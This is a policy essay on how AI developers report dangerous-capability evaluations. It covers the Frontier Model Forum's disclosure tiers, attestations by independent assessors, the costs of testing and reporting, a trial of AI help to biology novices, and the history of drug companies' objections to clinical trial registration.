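Shevlane and colleagues urged care with particular materials, but they still wanted developers to report their results, and suggested sharing risk assessments with auditors, researchers or the public before release. Developers have since become fairly relaxed about publishing scores. OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on a hacking test, which also let attackers know that the model was good at hacking. A company that advertises such a score cannot easily argue that scores in general are too dangerous to publish.

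### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, sorts information from biology tests by who should see it in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025). The tiers came out of expert discussions and reflect preliminary thinking across the Forum's member companies. They are meant to be cautious, so information reaches a wider audience only when there is high confidence that sharing it is safe.

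| Audience | Information from a biology test |
|---|---|
| The public | Research question; scientific field; outline of the methods; full methods and results for public benchmarks; description of any human participants; models tested\*; example tasks\*; method of analysis\*; main findings\*; limitations of the study |
| Trusted networks, such as government agencies, known researchers and other developers | Full threat models\*; detailed methods; detailed interpretation of the results\*; outline of the elicitation techniques\* |
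| Only those responsible for reducing the risk, such as the model's developer | Specific weaknesses of a model\*; training data; private datasets |

An asterisk marks information that may belong in a different tier, depending on the results. For example, the Forum would normally publish the main findings, but not a finding that confirmed a new biological threat.

The Frontier Model Forum places 11 of its 18 items in the public tier. It wants a benchmark report to include one example question, with hazardous details such as the name of a virus removed, and to explain the calculations well enough for readers to criticise them. It also wants developers to publish a study's limitations whatever the results. The Forum does take care over these risks, and its *AI-Bio Workstream* promises expert review before the Forum publishes anything on the subject. A developer that cites attackers as a reason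 to describe its biology tests in a sentence or two discloses much less than its own industry body recommends.

The Forum and STREAM differ most over elicitation. STREAM asks for a public list of the methods, while the Forum would keep even an outline within trusted networks. Many of the experts it consulted wanted this information to be public, but there was no consensus. The Forum suggests that developers could publish the hours they spent on elicitation or the general approach, such as giving the model tools.

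Some of the Forum's reasons for secrecy are commercial. It cites both misuse and "proprietary concerns" as reasons to keep training data private, and it allows companies to keep custom benchmarks within trusted networks because they are proprietary. A developer that withholds something under these tiers should state which reason applies. Otherwise, readers may assume that publishing a business secret would endanger the public.

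### What an attacker can learn from an omission

If developers decide whether to publish details based on their test results, attackers can learn something from an omission. Suppose one model in ten has a serious weakness in its safeguards, and developers withhold the details of their safeguard tests for all of those models and, for other reasons, for 5% of the rest. Out of 1,000 reports, 145 would omit the details, 100 of them because of a weakness. An attacker who noticed the omission could be 69% sure (100 ÷ 145) that the model had a serious weakness, compared with 10% before reading the report.

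A developer can prevent this by deciding before testing which details it will publish, and applying the same rule to every model. It would withhold details that could be dangerous in the worst case, at least until it had fixed any problem, and publish the rest. A fixed protocol would make this easier, so on this point the danger from attackers is a reason to plan in advance.

Some experts whom the Frontier Model Forum cites want more disclosure when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability. Outsiders need evidence to check such a claim, and details of how a model failed are less likely to help anyone misuse it. This reasoning seems sound for elicitation methods and the model's wrong answers, but it doesn't apply to the answer key, which is just as dangerous even if the model got every question wrong. Extra disclosure for weak models also wouldn't reveal much about strong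 ones, provided that developers announce every model's overall risk level anyway.

### Sorting a test report line by line

To see how the Forum's tiers would apply, suppose a developer has drafted a report on its tests of a fictional model, Larch, on biology questions.

| Contents of the draft | Audience |
|---|---|
| The test measures whether Larch can help a science graduate solve laboratory problems. | Public |
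| It has 150 questions with written answers. | Public |
| Three biologists with doctorates marked the answers and agreed on 88% of them. | Public |
| Staff tested the released version and a version without safeguards. | Public, unless this exposes a serious weakness |
| Without safeguards, Larch averaged 52% over ten runs, with a 95% interval from 47% to 57%. | Public |
| Twenty experts averaged 63%. | Public |
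| The developer decided beforehand that a score under 60% would rule out expert-level help. | Public |
| The test does not measure manual skill. | Public |
| An example question, with the organism and the technique removed | Public |
| Staff spent 300 hours on elicitation and let the model search the web. | Public, in outline |
| The prompts that raised the score most | Trusted networks |
| The full threat model, including the steps at which attackers usually fail | Trusted networks, or fewer people if the threat is very severe |
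| An analysis of which of those steps Larch helps with most | Trusted networks |
| A kind of request that gets past the safeguards | Private until the developer has fixed the problem |
| The complete set of questions and answers | Private |

The ten public entries describe the test and its results. The other five contain information about making a weapon or getting dangerous help from the model. Another draft might have more technical entries, so the ten-to-five split matters less than how easily most entries can be sorted.

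STREAM explicitly lets developers redact or omit sensitive material under six of its 28 criteria. These cover the example question, the instructions for human markers, the instructions for AI markers, attempts to bypass safeguards, elicitation, and disagreements about the results. Developers may withhold hazardous details under the other criteria too, but it is hard to see how reporting the number of runs could help an attacker.

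A reader can check from the ten public entries that the whole interval is below the 60% threshold. But its upper end is only three points below that, and better prompts might have raised it to the threshold. To rule this out, somebody has to examine the prompts, which the public cannot see.

### The hard cases

A full threat model is dangerous because it does some of an attacker's planning, listing the steps and identifying the hardest ones. Lewis and colleagues compare such information to pieces of a puzzle. A piece is most hazardous when it is hard to find and attackers already have most of the others. STREAM requires only three things in the public description of a threat: the kind of attacker, the broad kind of agent (such as a known virus), and the AI abilities that cause concern. A developer can supply these without describing an attack.

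It is harder to decide whether to publish an analysis of a model's mistakes, because the danger depends on how detailed the analysis is. It would be safe to report that a model answered 70% of general biology questions correctly and 40% of questions about laboratory problems. With a breakdown by individual technique, an attacker would know which of the model's answers to trust.

Publishing a weakness in a model's safeguards is less dangerous once the developer has fixed it. The Frontier Model Forum would allow wider sharing of the details after a fix or a set period, such as 12 months. This works for a model that runs only on the developer's computers. If people can download the model, the developer can't fix every copy, so even 12 months may be too short. A year may be too long for a model that the developer has withdrawn, unless its successor has the same weakness.

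The Forum's advice about whether to name a vulnerable model is inconsistent. It recommends withholding the name if the model has a weakness that could greatly increase the danger, but it also recommends giving the name if the model is already publicly available, so that outside experts can help reduce the risk. A developer that finds a serious weakness in a product already on sale could cite this advice to justify either naming the model or withholding its name.

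Developers could also publish anything that is already easy to find elsewhere. This is usually sensible, but Lewis and colleagues point out that it depends on the attacker. A skilled group would probably find such information on its own, while a large number of unskilled people might not. Many developers' threat models are about people with little training, so the fact that information is already online doesn't fully answer the objection.

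### How an attestation would work

A developer can use an attestation to withhold a dangerous detail without asking readers for complete trust. McCaslin and colleagues do not penalise the omission if the report confirms that an independent party, such as a government AI security institute, has received the detail, and includes that party's statement. This could solve the problem with Larch's prompts, but STREAM leaves several parts of the method undefined.

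It does not set qualifications for the independent assessor. At a minimum, the assessor has to understand the subject, store the information securely and have nothing to gain from a favourable conclusion. A contractor that wrote the test may know the most about it, but would be judging its own work. A government institute is more independent, though it may not have enough staff to check every report.

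STREAM also requires the attestation to be relevant to the missing information, but says little else about what it should contain. "We have received the prompts" would be relevant but almost useless. An assessor should state separately whether publishing the detail would be dangerous and whether the detail supports the developer's conclusion. For Larch, a useful attestation might read: "We read all the prompts and 40 of the model's answers. Publishing the prompts could help an attacker. Staff used the strongest methods we know of, and we found no sign that better prompts would have raised the score above 60%."

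In one of STREAM's sample passages, an imaginary developer reports that six government biosecurity experts confirmed its risk rating. Readers have only the developer's account of what the experts thought. A statement that the experts wrote and published themselves would be much better evidence.

The standard asks developers to summarise notable disagreements about the results, but it has no procedure for an assessor who disagrees with the developer. In the sample answer, three of the eight people on a safety team object, and an outside panel supports the company's view by two votes to one. A developer could report an assessor's objection in the same way, but it could also replace a critical assessor with a friendlier one. The protocol should therefore name the assessor before testing begins and commit the developer to publishing the attestation, whether or not it is favourable.

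If the developer and the assessor disagree only about whether a detail is dangerous, the developer should withhold the detail for now and publish the disagreement, because it can release the detail later. If the assessor doubts that the model is safe, the public should know. A statement such as "The withheld results do not support the company's conclusion" gives an attacker no technical help. It might suggest that the model is worth trying to misuse, which could justify a short delay while the developer strengthens its safeguards.

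### When reviewers disagree about the danger

Experts often differ about what is hazardous. *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), from the National Academies, records a workshop where James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, which makes DNA to order, described one such disagreement. His company had written a paper with Microsoft about AI tools that could alter proteins enough to get past some safety screening. Reviewers' opinions of the paper varied widely and tended to follow their own tolerance for risk. The most cautious could have an outsized influence, because the authors kept removing information until everyone was satisfied. Diggans concluded that the field needs more formal norms.

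Requiring every reviewer's approval leads to many cuts. If ten reviewers each have a 10% chance of objecting to a harmless passage, independently of one another, the chance that at least one objects is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If removal required a majority, the passage would almost always survive. But a majority could overrule the only specialist who recognised a real danger, so a sensible rule might let one reviewer delay publication and require that person to explain the risk to the others.

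The question reviewers are asked matters too. Nick Sofroniew of EvolutionaryScale, which makes AI models for designing proteins, told the same workshop that the company's outside experts had agreed fairly easily. The company had asked them to focus on concrete, immediate risks instead of imagined ones, which may explain the difference. These are only two cases, and the experts were judging different things. Reviewers also cannot easily find out who was right because, as Diggans pointed out, nobody can make a suspicious protein just to see whether it would be a good weapon.

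### Canada's advice on selective disclosure

In *What information should AI evaluators share?* (2026), the Canadian AI Safety Institute, part of the federal department ISED, advises evaluators of all kinds, including developers, to be as open as possible by default. It also advises "selective disclosure", which means withholding details that could enable misuse, compromise safety or spoil a test.

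The Canadian institute distinguishes between the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the system's developer or owner, who may need full details of a weakness to repair it. The Forum has similar audiences but treats uncertainty about a detail as a reason to keep it from the public, while the institute favours publication by default. But the institute would still withhold any feature of a test that could help people misuse a model, and a nervous developer could apply that exception very broadly.

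If a dataset is too dangerous to release, the institute advises the evaluator to explain how people created and checked it, describe its general characteristics, and possibly provide synthetic examples written to resemble the real questions. Larch's developer could do this for all 150 questions. The institute also wants evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer, which readers of an attestation would need to know.

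These substitutes help readers understand a test, but they don't prove that the developer ran it well. A developer could publish them alongside an attestation.

### Can harmless details add up?

Some biosecurity specialists think that judging details one at a time misses the danger. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (2018) argues that each citation of an already public hazard makes dangerous technical details a little easier to find, even though the citation seems almost harmless. The essay leaves out some citations for this reason. The worry may be stronger now because an attacker could ask an AI model to collect and combine scattered facts.

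Some of the other evidence concerns much richer material than a test report. According to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), more than 100 researchers have endorsed controls on certain infectious disease data that could help AI design deadly viruses. A model could learn far more from such data than from a table of test scores. Neither Shevlane and colleagues nor the Forum cites a case in which an AI test report helped an attacker. This is weak reassurance, since an attacker would be unlikely to admit using one and a government might keep the case secret.

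Details from many reports can together help an attacker only if they contain something useful. A thousand reports of sample sizes and error margins would still contain no instructions for making a weapon, but example questions could reveal more. If a company released 26 models a year and published a new example from each of ten biology tests every time, it would publish 260 questions a year. Even with the most dangerous words removed, someone could learn from them what experts consider important. The company could instead publish the same ten examples each time, and readers would lose very little.

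Whoever reviews a report for hazards should compare it with the company's earlier reports. A reporting standard makes this easier because each report contains the same kinds of facts, so experts can consider in advance which combinations might be dangerous.

### Can "hazard" become an excuse?

Critics fear that developers will withhold information as hazardous when it is merely embarrassing. Outsiders can rarely prove this because they cannot see what was withheld, but they can check whether developers publish the details that their own industry body considers safe to publish.

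The Forum published its tiers on 18 March 2025, including its advice to give one redacted example question for each benchmark. Over the next three and a half months, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all members of the Forum, released the three reports that *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* examined. None included an example question from a chemical or biological benchmark. Anthropic said one private 33-question test covered knowledge of biological weapons and specific steps in making them, but readers could not tell whether the questions required simple facts or difficult plans.

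A redacted example was possible, since OpenAI had published one in 2024. The danger of publication is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation for the omissions. Fear of attackers may still have played a part, or the companies may not have thought of including an example. The tiers were also new and voluntary, so the omissions don't show that anyone was hiding bad news.

Google's report also left out human experts' scores, although the Frontier Model Forum thinks publishing them would probably not increase the risk. Gemini 2.5 Pro outscored the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the others, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test. Leaving out the comparison made the model look less worrying. The report's critics do not accuse Google of calling the scores hazardous, so the omission was unhelpful but is not evidence of a false excuse.

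Secrecy can do harm even when the people responsible are sincere. Lewis and colleagues describe scientists who believed they had found a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins could not neutralise. The scientists withheld its genetic sequence to keep it from attackers, which also limited how many laboratories could work on a treatment. When other laboratories later received samples, their results contradicted the original findings about both the sequence and the antitoxins. The scientists had probably overestimated the danger, and their secrecy had made the mistake harder to find.

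AI tests can have the same problem. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that benchmarks were the only biology tests whose published results readers could clearly interpret. Benchmarks made up about 80% of Google DeepMind's biology tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 40% of Anthropic's. The companies had published too little about the rest, which include studies with human volunteers. These studies can come closer to a real threat than written questions do, and the Forum would keep their detailed methods within trusted networks or fully private. The public therefore most needs attestations for these studies.

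## The objection that standard testing and reporting cost too much

Human studies are the most expensive tests and the ones the public knows least about. Developers argue that thorough testing already costs a lot, that a fixed plan and a standard report would add to the cost, and that the money and staff would do more good elsewhere. This argument is hard to check because "cost" covers at least six things, and the proposals add to only some of them.

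| Cost | Would a fixed plan and a standard report add to it? |
|---|---|
| Computing to run the tests | No, unless the developer chooses to run a test more often |
| Experts who write questions and mark answers | No |
| Trials with human volunteers | No |
| Staff time to help external assessors | Only if the developer uses an assessor, for instance for an attestation |
| Delay to the release | Only if the report has to be ready by release day |
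| Writing the plan and the report | Yes |

A law that made every company run particular tests could raise all six costs.

### Running and building the tests

Computing bills have grown because many tests now have the model work as an agent, taking many steps with software tools instead of answering one question. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that running nine models once through nine agent benchmarks cost about $40,000, or roughly $500 for each model on each benchmark. Running everything eight times, for more reliable scores, would cost about $320,000. One of the most expensive tests, in which an agent tries to reproduce 20 research papers, costs about $9,500 per run.

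Prices from this autumn are similar. One pass of SWE-bench Verified, a common coding test, costs several hundred dollars with a leading model, according to *EarlyEval* (2026). *Video2World* (2026) has 222 tasks in which coding agents build simulations from videos. Running GPT-6 Astra on them cost about $6 per task, or $1,300 for the set. Customers pay these prices, while a developer running its own model pays less, although it gives up computing capacity it could have sold.

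Testing costs much more when testers want to know the most a model can do. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that about 8% of the tasks in one set of hacking tests were solvable only when the model could use more than 10 million tokens, the small pieces of text that it reads and writes. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models could usually complete hacking tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours. With a limit of 50 million, they could usually complete tasks that take about 14 hours.

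At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, a test of 100 tasks would cost up to $1,250 per run with the lower token limit and $25,000 with the higher one. A developer that wants to save money therefore has a reason to choose the lower limit, which makes its model look less capable. That choice may sometimes be reasonable, but the developer can still state the limit in its report at no cost.

Waiting for prices to fall would be a bad way to save money, because by the time a test cost less, many more people could also afford to use the ability it measured. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (Cottier, 2025) estimated that thorough testing of new abilities might cost millions of dollars a year, while the price of running a model at a given level of performance was falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. Even at the slowest of those rates, the $25,000 test would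 cost under $3,000 a year later.

Building the tests also costs money. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* puts the cost of developing a benchmark at tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, and some cost more. The head of a testing company told Axios about a request for a hacking test based on serious, unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, the company would have to buy the flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, so a test with 20 of them would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran it. This expense is a strong reason for developers to share tests, but it depends little on how they plan or report them.

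### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners with risky laboratory work ran from June to August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly divided 153 people with almost no laboratory experience into two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but not AI. The other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

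The participants worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. They had five tasks, three of which together represented the main steps in producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the methods or told them which materials to use. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%. None of these differences was statistically significant in the full sample. Combining all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

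So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Its designers had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent virologists, but much weaker evidence about smaller effects or today's models.

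The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, according to METR (2026), and took four people more than a year. During the eight weeks of laboratory work, developers released four new frontier models, so a fixed protocol could not sensibly require such a trial for every release.

But the trial was also carefully planned and reported. Hong and colleagues registered their plan before the participants began, and followed the CONSORT checklist. They loosened the plan when it proved too strict. On the second day they added an easier pass mark for the first task so that more people could move on. After the laboratory work ended, but before they knew who had used AI, they cut the amount of virus required for success to a fifth of the original figure. Recording these changes must have taken only a tiny part of the team's year. The Frontier Model Forum helped pay for the work.

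### Cheap tests and strong evidence

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes three kinds of assessment, which differ in cost and in how directly they measure a danger.

| Assessment | What the developer finds out | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Relative capability | Whether the new model is weaker than, or similar to, one that it has already found acceptably safe | Days |
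| Bottleneck | Whether the model has a skill that experts think most attackers lack | A few days to two weeks, or longer if the results are worrying |
| Threat simulation | Whether the model helps people, or works alone, in a realistic imitation of an attack | Eight weeks in the trial with 153 novices |

A relative assessment relies mostly on automated benchmarks. It takes few resources, but it cannot show how a higher score would translate into real-world danger. A threat simulation gives the most direct evidence, but the Forum calls such studies "extremely resource intensive" and doubts that they are feasible, or even informative, for every model. A developer would normally start with the relative assessment and continue only if the result did not settle the question, although the Forum says the types of assessment may overlap in practice.

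The Forum also suggests running human studies periodically to measure the risk from current models in general. METR suggests two such trials a year, with benchmarks for each model in between. SecureBio explains how trials and benchmarks could improve each other. If participants in a trial kept failing at one step because the AI gave them bad advice, researchers could write benchmark questions about that step and test every later model on them. If a new model answered correctly, the old trial would no longer offer much reassurance, and it would be time for another. This works only if the trial's records show where people failed and what the AI told them, so better records make a $1.9 million trial useful for longer.

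The Forum accepts that writing a plan in advance helps prevent testers from "fishing" for a result. It thinks pre-registration can still be undesirable, because testers often discover faults only once an experiment is under way, but it does not say that writing a plan costs too much. Hong and colleagues dealt with faults discovered midway by recording their changes.

### Do reports take staff away from safety work?

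Even a company that can afford more computing cannot quickly hire more people who understand both AI and virology. The more time those people spend filling in forms, the less they have to find dangerous abilities. Microsoft complained about this when the EU was drafting its code. METR gives some support to the worry, since it considers a lack of talent, especially for running complicated studies, a bigger obstacle to more trials than a lack of money.

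The burden of reporting depends on who has to do it. An expert has to explain why a score of 60% matters, but copying the number of runs from a log takes no expertise, and a computer can do it better. McCaslin and colleagues hope that STREAM's checklist and template might even save testers time, though they do not measure this.

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built a system, described in *Evaluation Cards*, that fills in much of a report automatically. It combines descriptions of benchmarks, which an AI model has extracted from papers and websites, with logs from common testing programs and catalogues of models. Software converts the different formats and matches different names for the same model. Reuel and colleagues chose this approach because earlier schemes had asked staff to fill in forms by hand, often repeating what was already in a model report, and few had done so.

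The system covered more than 5,800 models and about 100,000 results. In 96.5% of cases, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. The missing settings were usually the maximum answer length and the "temperature", which controls how much a model's answers vary. None of the agent tests had an entry for the limits on the agent's run, although AISI found that such limits can greatly change the result.

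Where a developer and an outsider had both reported a result for the same model and benchmark, the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' entries contained none. These figures probably exaggerate the gap, because some developers may have published a setting in a document that the software did not read. But a person or program had to choose each setting before the test could run, so a shortage of experts such as virologists is unlikely to explain why a setting such as temperature is missing.

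Even with automation, a person still has to write the fixed protocol. Reuel and colleagues deliberately left out most decisions that testers make before a run, because these rarely leave a public record that software could collect. One interviewee said that the cards saved a huge amount of time, but this was time spent reading results. Reuel and colleagues did not measure how many hours a developer would save in writing the cards.

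### The price of a report on ten tests

Suppose a large developer runs ten automated tests on a new model and already writes a short model report. The hours below are assumptions and cover only the extra work of planning and reporting to a standard.

| Extra work | Hours per test | Hours for ten tests |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the plan and recording changes | 6 | 60 |
| Collecting settings and scores | 4 | 40 |
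| Explaining the threat, the marking and the comparison with humans | 6 | 60 |
| Checking for secrets and hazards | 4 | 40 |
| Explaining the overall conclusion | – | 40 |
| Total | | 240 |

The report would take an extra 240 hours of work, which would cost $72,000 at $300 an hour, a rate meant to be generous even for a well-paid researcher, including overheads. Software that collected every setting and score would save only 40 of those hours, because most of the work requires judgement. On these assumptions, automation only partly answers the complaint about staff.

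Suppose five of the ten tests are question sets that cost $500 per run, the other five are agent tests that cost $5,000 per run, and the developer runs each test ten times. Computing would cost $275,000. If setting up a test and bringing out the model's full ability took 100 hours per test, staff time would add $300,000, for a total testing cost of $575,000. Planning and reporting would add about 13% to that. If the developer also paid for a trial on the scale of the one with 153 novices, planning and reporting would add about 3%.

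The $72,000 is tiny compared with the company's other spending. Hugging Face mentions training costs of $50 million to $100 million for a frontier model, and $72,000 is 0.14% of the lower figure. It is also 0.014% of $500 million, the yearly revenue at which California's heavier duties begin.

The estimate of hours could be too low. When the US Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports from developers of advanced AI, it estimated that they would take 5,000 hours a year across as many as 15 companies, or 333 hours each. Three industry groups called this a serious underestimate (Rinehart, 2025, *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*). Rinehart also asked several AI models how long it would take to comply with an early version of the RAISE Act, and their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours for the first year (2025, *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*). Asking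 chatbots is a weak method, and that version of the bill required much more than a report, including audits. But even 2,810 hours at $300 an hour would cost $843,000, or 0.17% of $500 million.

Supporters of regulation have produced low figures too. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) put the cost of meeting the strictest EU proposal at the time at 0.07% to 1.34% of the total investment in a model. The group wanted stricter rules, so it had an interest in finding a low cost. Even so, the highest estimates from the critic and the supporters are both less than 2% of what a large company earns or invests.

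Delaying a release or helping external assessors could easily cost more than the $72,000 report. If a new model would bring in an extra $50 million a year, each day of delay would postpone about $137,000 of revenue, though a later reporting deadline would avoid the delay. If two employees spent six weeks helping external assessors, their 480 hours would cost $144,000.

A company with frequent releases would spend more time on reporting over a year. If it wrote four full reports at 240 hours each, and a 20-hour note on the quick screening of each of its 26 releases, the work would take 1,480 hours, or about three-quarters of one person's working year.

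### The same report at a small company

Now suppose a company with $10 million in yearly revenue and one safety specialist has to write the same report. It has no templates or experience with such reports, so the work takes twice as long. Its specialist costs $150 an hour, half the hourly rate of the large company's staff.

| | Large developer | Small company |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $500 million | $10 million |
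| Safety staff | 100 | 1 |
| Extra hours for the report | 240 | 480 |
| Share of the safety staff's year | 0.12% | 24% |
| Extra cost | $72,000 | $72,000 |
| Share of revenue | 0.014% | 0.72% |

The small company could probably afford the report, but its only specialist would spend 12 weeks on it and might have to stop testing in the meantime, so the complaint about diverted staff is convincing in this case. The tests would be an even heavier burden, since $275,000 of computing is almost 3% of the company's revenue and a $1.9 million trial would take 19%.

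A shorter assessment would often be enough. If the company's model is clearly weaker than one that another developer has tested thoroughly, the company might need only a relative assessment with three benchmarks, which could be done in days. Writing the report would take about 100 hours at the large developer's pace (20 for each of the three tests, plus 40 for the conclusion).

To make that comparison, however, the small company has to know how the larger one ran its tests. If the larger company's report does not include the settings, the small company must pay to test both models, assuming it can get access to the other model. Detailed reports from the leading developers would therefore make testing cheaper for smaller companies.

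### Size thresholds and their gaps

Lawmakers have mostly dealt with small companies by exempting them. New York's law has the same computing threshold as California's, 10^26 operations. The EU's threshold for its strictest duties is a tenth of that. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimated that reaching even this lower threshold cost tens of millions of euros, and said that only a handful of companies had done it. A company with $10 million in revenue is very unlikely to reach either threshold unless investors pay for it. New York's law also does not cover companies that only build products on other developers' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

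Like California, New York reserves its heaviest duties for companies with large revenues, but every frontier developer there, whatever its revenue, must publish a transparency report when it releases a model. This division seems sensible, since a report is one of the cheaper duties and any company that can pay for such a large training run can pay someone to describe the tests.

Both measures are crude. A laboratory that has raised $2 billion from investors but sells almost nothing would escape the heavier duties, although it could easily afford them. Training computation is an imperfect guide to danger. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers may use a computing threshold to decide which models can skip testing, but would look more closely at a small model with specialised abilities, such as one trained mainly on biological sequences. A training threshold also excludes the computing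 that a model uses after training, which made a large difference in AISI's tests.

Governments can adjust the thresholds as they learn more. The European Commission may change the EU's threshold, and California's technology department may advise the legislature on redefining which companies the state's bill covers, according to a California Assembly analysis.

Larger companies still have an advantage among those above the thresholds, because a fixed cost takes a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. In the example above, the share was 50 times larger. Rinehart worries that the costs of AI rules could fall disproportionately on "smaller innovators". The concern is reasonable, but it supports lighter duties only for smaller companies, even when a company with billions in revenue raises it.

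The cost of testing may favour the largest companies more than the cost of reporting does. Hugging Face warns that if only frontier developers can afford reliable tests, they will judge their own models with little outside checking. It mainly suggests more standard documentation. A developer, a university and an auditor may each pay for nearly the same test because none of them publishes detailed results in a form the others can use. Some developers would need to redact their test logs first, but logs from ordinary coding and science benchmarks usually contain little that needs redacting.

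Companies could also share the cost of human trials. METR suggests pooled contributions and points out that adding another model is fairly easy once the participants are in place. Two trials a year at $1.9 million each would cost $3.8 million. If developers paid in proportion to their revenue, one with 1% of the group's total would contribute $38,000. The largest contributors might then expect to control the design. Under the 2025 trial's rules, funders could give advice but had no authority over how the researchers ran it.

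## How drug companies' objections to trial registration fared

AI developers base their objections partly on predictions, for example that rivals will copy whatever a report reveals and that paperwork will slow research. Drug companies made similar predictions twenty years ago, when medical journals and the World Health Organization (WHO) asked them to register clinical trials. To register a trial, researchers enter the drug, the number of patients, the outcome they will measure and other main details in a public database before the first patient joins.

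The pressure to register trials came from a scandal over Paxil, an antidepressant sold by GlaxoSmithKline (GSK). In June 2004, New York's attorney general sued the company for withholding unfavourable results from trials in children. *Registering transparency* (Fernández-González, 2023) quotes a 1998 company memo saying it would be "commercially unacceptable" to state that the drug had not been shown to work. A 2001 article on one of these trials concluded that Paxil was effective and well tolerated in adolescents, although one of its tables contained data on suicide risk.

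### The journal editors' rule

In September 2004, the editors of 11 medical journals announced that they would consider a trial for publication only if the researchers had registered it before enrolling patients. The rule covered trials that began enrolling after 1 July 2005, and earlier trials had to be registered by 13 September 2005. The editors had no legal power over drug companies, but companies that wanted doctors to prescribe their drugs needed to publish in the journals that doctors read.

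The editors expected companies to complain about bureaucratic delay and about rivals reading their research plans. They thought greater public confidence in research would make up for the drawbacks of disclosure. They also exempted the earliest trials, which look for serious toxicity or measure how the body processes a drug.

Many entries in the American government's public registry lacked useful information in important fields. De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues (2005) complained in *Update on Trials Registration* that some companies had entered "investigational drug" instead of the drug's name, although American law required the name. The editors then adopted a list of 20 items agreed on at a WHO meeting, and said they would treat a meaningless entry like a missing one.

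The editors also conceded that compulsory registration might slow innovation if it covered small trials that explore how a disease works or help researchers plan a larger trial. For two years, each editor could decide case by case whether to consider an unregistered trial of this kind, and the researchers had to justify not registering it.

### The five items companies wanted to hold back

Drug companies were willing to publish 15 of the 20 items, many of which were administrative. They wanted to be able to delay publishing the other five or never publish them.

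| Disputed item | What researchers had to enter |
|---|---|
| Scientific title | The treatment, the condition and the outcome |
| Intervention | The drug's name, or the company's serial number for a new drug, with details such as dose and duration |
| Target sample size | How many patients the trial would enrol |
| Primary outcome | The main thing the trial would measure, and when |
| Key secondary outcomes | Other planned measurements, and when |

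The American biotechnology industry's association, BIO (2005), argued in a letter to the WHO that a rival could use the five items to work out what a small company was pursuing and copy the whole programme. Investors would then have less reason to pay for new research. BIO said that a product took 15 years to develop on average and that over 85% of its members had fewer than 100 employees.

BIO also argued that registering a trial might block a patent on a new use or dose for a drug. An inventor generally cannot patent something that is already public, and the registry entry might count as publication. A company that had planned to seek the patent once the trial succeeded could then be too late.

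A company could avoid losing a patent through early disclosure by applying for it before registering the trial. Humphreys, in *Clinical trials initiative*, reports that the industry disliked this solution because a patent lasts for a fixed time, so applying earlier makes it expire earlier and leaves fewer years of sales without competition. For most drugs, the harm was the loss of some profitable time at the end of the patent, which is much less alarming than losing the patent altogether. GSK's director of research policy told Humphreys that early disclosure could prevent a patent "in rare circumstances".

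Companies proposed putting the sensitive items in a closed archive that journal editors could consult later. Editors could then have caught a company that changed its main outcome after seeing the results, but only if they checked the archive. Krleža-Jerić (2005), in *Clinical Trial Registration*, pointed out that the public would have only five facts describing the trial itself: a brief title, the condition, the main entry criteria, the type of study and whether it was still recruiting. Other researchers could not tell whether they were about to expose patients to a drug that someone else was already testing. It was also unclear who would approve the reasons for secrecy or decide when it should end.

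The objection narrowed when companies said how often they would use it. Rockhold and Krall (2006), in *Clinical Trials Registration*, wrote on behalf of GSK that delays would be "by exception only". GSK would hold back a single item, for some early trials, with the approval of its chief medical officer, Krall himself. They thought an archive was too elaborate for so few cases and suggested reviewing the practice after 12 to 18 months. The offer was reasonable but hard to reconcile with the warning that registration would endanger innovation in general.

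### What the WHO decided

The WHO put the question to a scientific advisory group that included researchers and editors as well as employees of GSK and the biotechnology company Amgen. In its report, which appears in *臨床研究登録の動向について* (2008) from Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare, the group said that immediate disclosure of all 20 items was critical on scientific grounds.

On 19 May 2006, after two years of consultation, the WHO ruled out any delay in disclosure. Fleck reported in *No delayed disclosure for registration of clinical trials* that the WHO also asked researchers to register every trial, including the earliest-phase trials that the editors had exempted. Registration with the WHO's network was voluntary.

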